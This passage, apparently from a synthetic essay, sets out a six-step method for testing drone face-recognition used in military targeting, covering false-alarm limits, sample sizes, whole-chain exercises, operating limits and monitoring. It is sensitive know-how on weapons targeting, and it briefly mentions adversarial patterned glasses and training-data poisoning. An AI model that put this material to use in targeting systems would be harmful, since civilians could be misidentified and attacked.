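For an attack, the statement should cover at least the place, the range, the light, the local population, the watchlist and the intelligence the force will already have. One statement might read, "Confirm in daylight, from 100 to 200 metres, that a man at a known house is the commander whom analysts expect to find there, using one photograph less than five years old." Another might read, "Find any of 880 listed people in a market." The same drone and software could do both, but the two uses would need very different tests.

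*Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios*, the Oak Ridge study that organised its tests by mission, offers a practical model. Its testers recorded the weather and air turbulence every minute, so they could link each video clip to the conditions during filming. They could also withhold information from the software, such as the make of the camera, to imitate operations where that information would be unavailable.

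Lawyers and engineers would have to write the statement together. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) argues that weapons developers need to know the relevant law, and that lawyers need to know how forces will use a weapon before they can write meaningful guidelines for it.

### Step 2: Fix the tolerable false alarm rate beforehand

The tolerable false alarm rate depends on the stated use. At the house, the man is as likely as not to be the target. With FarSight's miss rate of about 45%, an attacker there can be 95% sure of a match only if the false alarm rate is no higher than 2.9%. In the crowd of 10,000, the same certainty requires a rate no higher than about 1 in 35,000.

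Both limits depend on the miss rate, so testers must measure it first, at the threshold the force intends to use. They can estimate it to within five percentage points with a fairly small sample of about 400 listed people.

The force also needs a limit on watchlist errors, since even a perfect matcher cannot correct them. The 95% figure does not come from the law, so a named official would have to choose and defend it.

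Officials should set all these numbers before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to relax the limit when the system fails, as British police chiefs lowered their threshold when searches produced too few leads. Testers can also mislead themselves by trying many thresholds on the same footage and reporting the best result. They should instead set the threshold using one group of people and test it on another.

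### Step 3: Calculate the sample

Suppose a system has a chance p of raising a false alarm each time it encounters a stranger. The chance that it encounters n strangers without a false alarm is (1 − p)^n. If a test produces no false alarms, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of approximately

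p = 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 35,000, testers need about 105,000 encounters without a false alarm. The 95% is confidence in the test result, not the chance that a particular match is correct. Each encounter must be with a different person, because someone who resembles nobody on the watchlist may never trigger a false match, however often he walks past the camera. An encounter should include everything the camera records while the person is in view, so that a false match in any frame counts as a failure.

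An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If testers want the same assurance for people from five regions, of two sexes, in five age groups and at four distances, they must test 5 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations. The table shows what this would require.

| Use | False alarm limit | Error-free encounters needed | Encounters for 200 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a man at a house | 2.9% | about 100 | about 21,000 |
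| Searching the crowd, missing 45% of listed people | 1 in 35,000 | 105,000 | 21 million |
| Searching the crowd, missing 90% of listed people | 1 in 190,000 | 570,000 | 114 million |

The same person could walk past the camera at all four ranges, so 21 million encounters would require about 5 million people. The house is about a thousand times easier to test because much of the identification comes from the crew's earlier intelligence. But the 100 strangers in that test should include brothers and other relatives of the enrolled people, since they are the most likely to be at the door.

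Existing tests are far too small to show that a system's false-alarm rate is low enough for the crowd. The main BRIAR test that Liu and colleagues used had 424 subjects. Even with no false alarms, it could have shown only that the rate was below about 0.7%. Oak Ridge's drone test had 44 subjects, so the same result would have shown only a rate below about 7%. If testers could use all 3,194 people whom BRIAR's organisers and research teams filmed for training, a test with no false alarms would show a rate below about 0.1%.

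Armed forces have set themselves untestable requirements before. In an illustration from the National Academies, a component must fail no more than once in 2,000 hours, but testers have only 600 hours to test it. Even if nothing fails, they can show only that failures occur less than about once in 200 hours.

A good system might also fail a test that permits no false alarms. If its true false alarm rate were 1 in 350,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, it would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 105,000 encounters, so it would fail in about 52 of the 200 combinations. Testers could allow up to three false alarms in 271,000 encounters. This would give the same assurance and give the system a 99% chance of passing in each combination, but the full test would grow to 54 million encounters.

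Narrowing the system's use reduces the testing needed more than any statistical method does. A force that will operate in one country and at one range has ten combinations to test, which takes about a million encounters. If its watchlist contains only young men, it could test young men separately and everyone else together, which takes 210,000 encounters. It would then have no separate figure for old women, though they are unlikely to resemble anyone on that list.

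Testers could use passers-by as the strangers instead of recruiting all these people. If they loaded a street camera with a watchlist of people known to be elsewhere, every match would be false. London's police scan more than 105,000 faces in an average fortnight, although many are the same commuters scanned repeatedly. The people on the test watchlist would need to match those on the real one in origin, sex and age. This method would give only an overall rate of false matches, because testers would not know the passers-by's ages or origins. It would also involve scanning people who had not agreed to take part. Zwanenburg argues that privacy and data protection law requires developers to process no more personal data than necessary and to keep it secure.

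### What modelling and synthetic faces can save

Testers can get more comparisons from each volunteer by comparing every volunteer with all the others. If 13,600 people each supply a drone image and a stored photograph, they form about 92 million pairs. If the software falsely matches none of these pairs, that would suggest a false match rate below 1 in 31 million. That rate is low enough for the crowd search if the software compares a face with 880 watchlist entries one at a time.

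This overstates the evidence, because the same face appears in many pairs and one man with a common-looking face may cause several of the errors. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a widely used collection of photographs of 3,531 people. The collection has 6.2 million pairs of people, but at a false match rate of one in a million those pairs gave only as much evidence as 2.7 million independent comparisons. If the same proportion held for the drone test, the number of people needed would rise from 13,600 to about 21,000, still only a fifth of 105,000.

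Testers therefore have to measure how far the errors depend on one another before they calculate a margin of error. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five images each. Three of the six methods they tried could have led a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse. When a test finds no errors, the simplest textbook method also wrongly gives a margin of zero, as if the system were perfect. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, adjusted for repeated faces.

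Testers could also use a statistical model that assumes, for example, that greater range multiplies false alarms by the same factor for every group. They would then estimate about 13 quantities instead of a separate rate for each of 200 combinations. But such assumptions can be wrong. In NIST's results for the CloudWalk algorithm, the effect of age on women's false match rates varied so much between countries that a model with one age effect for all of them would have been badly wrong for some. Testers could use a model to decide where to collect more data, then test the riskiest combinations directly.

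Synthetic data can help in a similar way. Software can add blur, darkness or turbulence to clear pictures of real people, so testers can try hundreds of conditions without flying a drone. Liu and colleagues write that simulations based on the physics of light are faithful but need a lot of computing power, while faster ones often have little physical basis. Testers would have to film some of the same people outdoors to check that the simulated images produce scores similar to those from real footage.

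Entirely synthetic faces are weaker evidence. DigiFace-1M, a collection listed by Dai and colleagues, contains 99,999 invented people, nearly enough for the 105,000 encounters. But the false match rate depends on how alike real people are, and how well a generator reproduces that depends on its design and training data. If its developers used few faces from a region, the faces it generates for that region may be too similar or too varied. The generator may also leave out family resemblance. Failures on synthetic faces would justify investigating a system, but a million error-free comparisons of such faces would not establish its error rate on real people.

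The web offers many photographs of real faces, and Dai and colleagues used real faces to build a test that can measure a false match rate of 1 in 100 million. But web photographs do not show faces as a drone would see them, and developers may have trained the algorithm on the same people. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, removing people who also appeared in a large training collection raised the miss rate 14-fold at a false match rate of one in a million. The network had learned to separate those people, so when they were included, the highest similarity scores between different people were unusually low and the test produced too low a threshold. An army that used this threshold would get more false matches than it expected.

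### Step 4: Test the whole chain

The Defense Science Board (2024) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks whether a system can meet its design requirements, from operational testing, which checks whether it meets its operational intent. A test of false matches is mainly developmental. Whether an attack hits a lawful target also depends on the watchlist, the camera, the person who reviews the match and the opportunity to abort.

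Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives a legal reason for examining these parts together. He regards Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a single weapon system because an uninterrupted chain leads from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. By the same reasoning, a drone's camera, matcher and warhead form one system if a match triggers the attack. Buchan also thinks Lavender requires a legal review, even though humans make the final decisions, because it informs targeting and so directly affects Israel's offensive capability. He reads Article 36 more broadly than Zwanenburg does.

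A force could test the whole process, from watchlist to attack decision, in an exercise with actors whose roles the organisers know. Analysts would compile a watchlist from invented intelligence files, following their normal procedures. Some files would describe civilians or people who had left the armed group, and a few would contain a relative's photograph. The crew would then fly the real drone over a mock village and decide whom to attack. The organisers would keep false matches as rare as in a real operation, because reviewers overlook rare errors more often than common ones.

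Some listed actors would surrender or pretend to be wounded after the software had matched them, and others would walk into a group of children. The organisers would sometimes cut the drone's link to its operators. The main result would be the share of simulated launches that would have hit someone who was not a lawful target. The organisers should also report the cause of each mistake, how often the camera failed to capture a usable face, and how often the crew wrongly rejected a correct match.

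Testing each part separately would not give the same answer, because the software's errors and the reviewer's are related. The exercise can be much smaller than the search for rare false alarms. For example, 300 surrenders without a failure would show that the crew misses fewer than 1 in 100. But people who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than they would be during a war, so this result could be optimistic.

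### Step 5: Set operating limits

Test results should determine when a force may use the system. Murray gives the example of face recognition that is acceptable by day but not at night. The force can limit such a system to daylight use, but it must still be able to verify the target's identity, as Article 57 requires.

Buchan gives the similar example of an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun. It distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Buchan would have the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in suitable conditions. The ICRC casebook supports such conditional approval, because it explains that a weapon's lawfulness depends partly on how a force expects to use it.

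"Daylight" is too vague a limit for face recognition, because a man may stand in deep shadow at noon. Better limits would specify conditions the system can measure: the light on the face, the size of the face in pixels, the angle of the head and the distance from the camera. They should also cover the length of the watchlist, the age of the photographs and the population on which testers measured the error rate. If the test used a watchlist of 500 people, an officer should not be able to add another 5,000 without a new test.

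A checklist may not be enough when an officer has seconds to decide. The software should withhold any match outside the tested limits and display the reason, such as "face too small". This goes further than Murray or Buchan propose, but it extends Grother's advice to keep abnormal images away from the algorithm. A commander could still attack on other evidence, but could not cite the match.

Software could not enforce every limit by refusing to operate. It can measure the size of a face, but it may not be able to tell whether the person comes from an untested community or is the target's brother, so the crew would have to check those limits using other intelligence. For conditions between those tested, the safe rule is to apply the stricter limit. For example, a system that passed at noon and failed at night should not operate at dusk until someone has tested it at dusk.

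### Step 6: Monitor use, investigate strikes and retest

For every match, the force should keep the image, the score, the threshold, the software version, the watchlist entry and the reviewer's decision, so that investigators can trace a false match. If it also recorded the light and range, as Oak Ridge recorded the weather, investigators could check whether the crew had stayed within the limits.

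The force can then compare the number of false alarms in use with the number expected. At a rate of 1 in 35,000, a system that scans 35,000 strangers should produce one false alarm on average. It would produce four or more only about 2% of the time, so four would be a good reason to suspend the system. The force can count false alarms most easily at checkpoints, where soldiers can ask a person for documents. It cannot infer a drone's false alarm rate from checkpoint results, but a sudden rise at checkpoints could reveal a faulty update or watchlist that both share.

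Scores below the threshold are useful too. Almost everyone the system scans is a stranger, so these scores should normally stay in the same range from week to week. If they rise after the force moves the system to another province, false matches will probably become more common, and the force can raise the threshold or stop using the system before attacking anyone by mistake.

Investigators also need to find out who died in each strike. Even if they established that 100 strikes had all hit the intended person, the rate of mistaken identity could be as high as 3%. If they could identify the dead in only 50 of those strikes, and found no mistakes, the rate could be about 6%, or higher if mistakes were more common among the unidentified. Strike records can therefore help investigators detect a bad system, but the system still has to be tested before use.

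Buchan would require a new legal review after a material change to a weapon, but not the continuous review throughout its life that Australia proposes for autonomous weapons. Making a drone lighter so that it uses less fuel would not require a new review, in Buchan's view, because the change does not affect how the drone works. A force should at least repeat the accuracy test after installing a new neural network or camera, or lowering the threshold.

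Testers could rerun the new software on stored footage, which costs much less than filming 105,000 people again. But if developers see the results of every attempt, they may gradually adjust the software to that footage. NIST reduces this problem by hiding its images from developers, and testers should also keep some footage unused.

### Objections that limit a test

An army cannot recruit a random sample of the population in enemy territory, but it can test refugees, emigrants and people in areas it or its allies control. NIST has used visa and border photographs to measure error rates for people from many countries. These people may differ from those who stayed, since emigrants may come disproportionately from one ethnic group. Zwanenburg warns that military data are scarce and that data from past operations may not suit future ones. If an army cannot test people comparable to the population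 it would scan, it has no valid test for that use and cannot claim a known error rate.

People in war also change their appearance. Oak Ridge's volunteers changed clothes between recordings, but each took part for only one day, so the test could not measure the effect of months of hunger or ageing. Testers can invite the same volunteers back a year later and film them in scarves, in smoke or with simulated injuries. Most of these changes will cause misses, and the system can skip searches on faces that are largely covered.

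Conditions also drift, a term Zwanenburg uses for the gradual separation between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new season, a new camera or the arrival of displaced people could cause it. Monitoring can detect some drift, and approval can expire after a fixed period unless testers renew it. Neither measure protects people between a change and its discovery, so the force needs to set the threshold with a margin of safety.

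Buchan also notes that developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may be "more luck than judgement". A large random sample addresses this concern for the conditions tested, because a system with a high false-alarm rate would be very unlikely to get through 105,000 encounters without a false alarm. The sample does not show how the system would perform in other conditions, which is another reason to enforce operating limits.

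Secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check, and Buchan notes that it raises doubts about the rigor of weapons reviews. An army may reasonably fear that an enemy who learned its system fails at dusk would move then. It could still publish its method, sample size and error rates for each group, while keeping the range and light limits classified. Independent inspectors with security clearance could examine the rest.

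According to SIPRI (2015), a Swedish peace research institute, states also have a strong incentive to share information about weapons reviews because testing autonomous features is expensive and complex. Allies could share footage and testing sites even if each had to make its own legal decision. An internal test can be valid even if it is kept secret, but civilians and courts would have little reason to trust the result.

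### Objections that defeat a test

The statistical guarantee does not hold against deliberate deception. The calculation of 3/n assumes that the people in the test resemble those the system will encounter, but an enemy can look for a case the testers missed. Zwanenburg describes glasses and hats with patterns that can cause face recognition systems to make mistakes, often with high confidence. An enemy might use them to hide a commander or to make someone else resemble him. Someone could also tamper with the training data so that a particular pattern triggers a false match. Specialists can try to deceive the system before deployment and correct the weaknesses they find, but they cannot calculate the chance that another remains. An attacking force that suspects deception needs evidence that does not depend on the image.

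A test of crowd searches from drones may need too large a sample to be practical. A force using police cameras at close range could gather 105,000 encounters in weeks, but an army could not realistically film 21 million from the air with reliable information on each person's age and origin. Modelling could reduce the number, but it would rely on assumptions that have failed for some groups. An army could test a narrower search, or use the software only to suggest people for analysts to investigate. If it does neither, it cannot show that the error rate is low enough for everyone in the crowd. Sample size is much less of a problem for confirming a man's identity at a house, where about 100 suitable strangers may be enough for each combination.

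The most serious objection is that a matching test can show how reliably the software identifies people, but not whether those people are lawful targets. The exercise with actors only partly answers this objection. It can measure how often analysts and crews make mistakes when the organisers know who is playing a fighter, but in a real war nobody has a complete and correct list of the fighters.

An audit can partly check the real watchlist. If independent analysts re-examined 300 entries chosen at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries contained errors they were able to detect. But they would probably use much of the same intelligence as the original analysts, so both groups might believe an informant who had falsely accused a man. The Israeli army's reported check of Lavender had this weakness.
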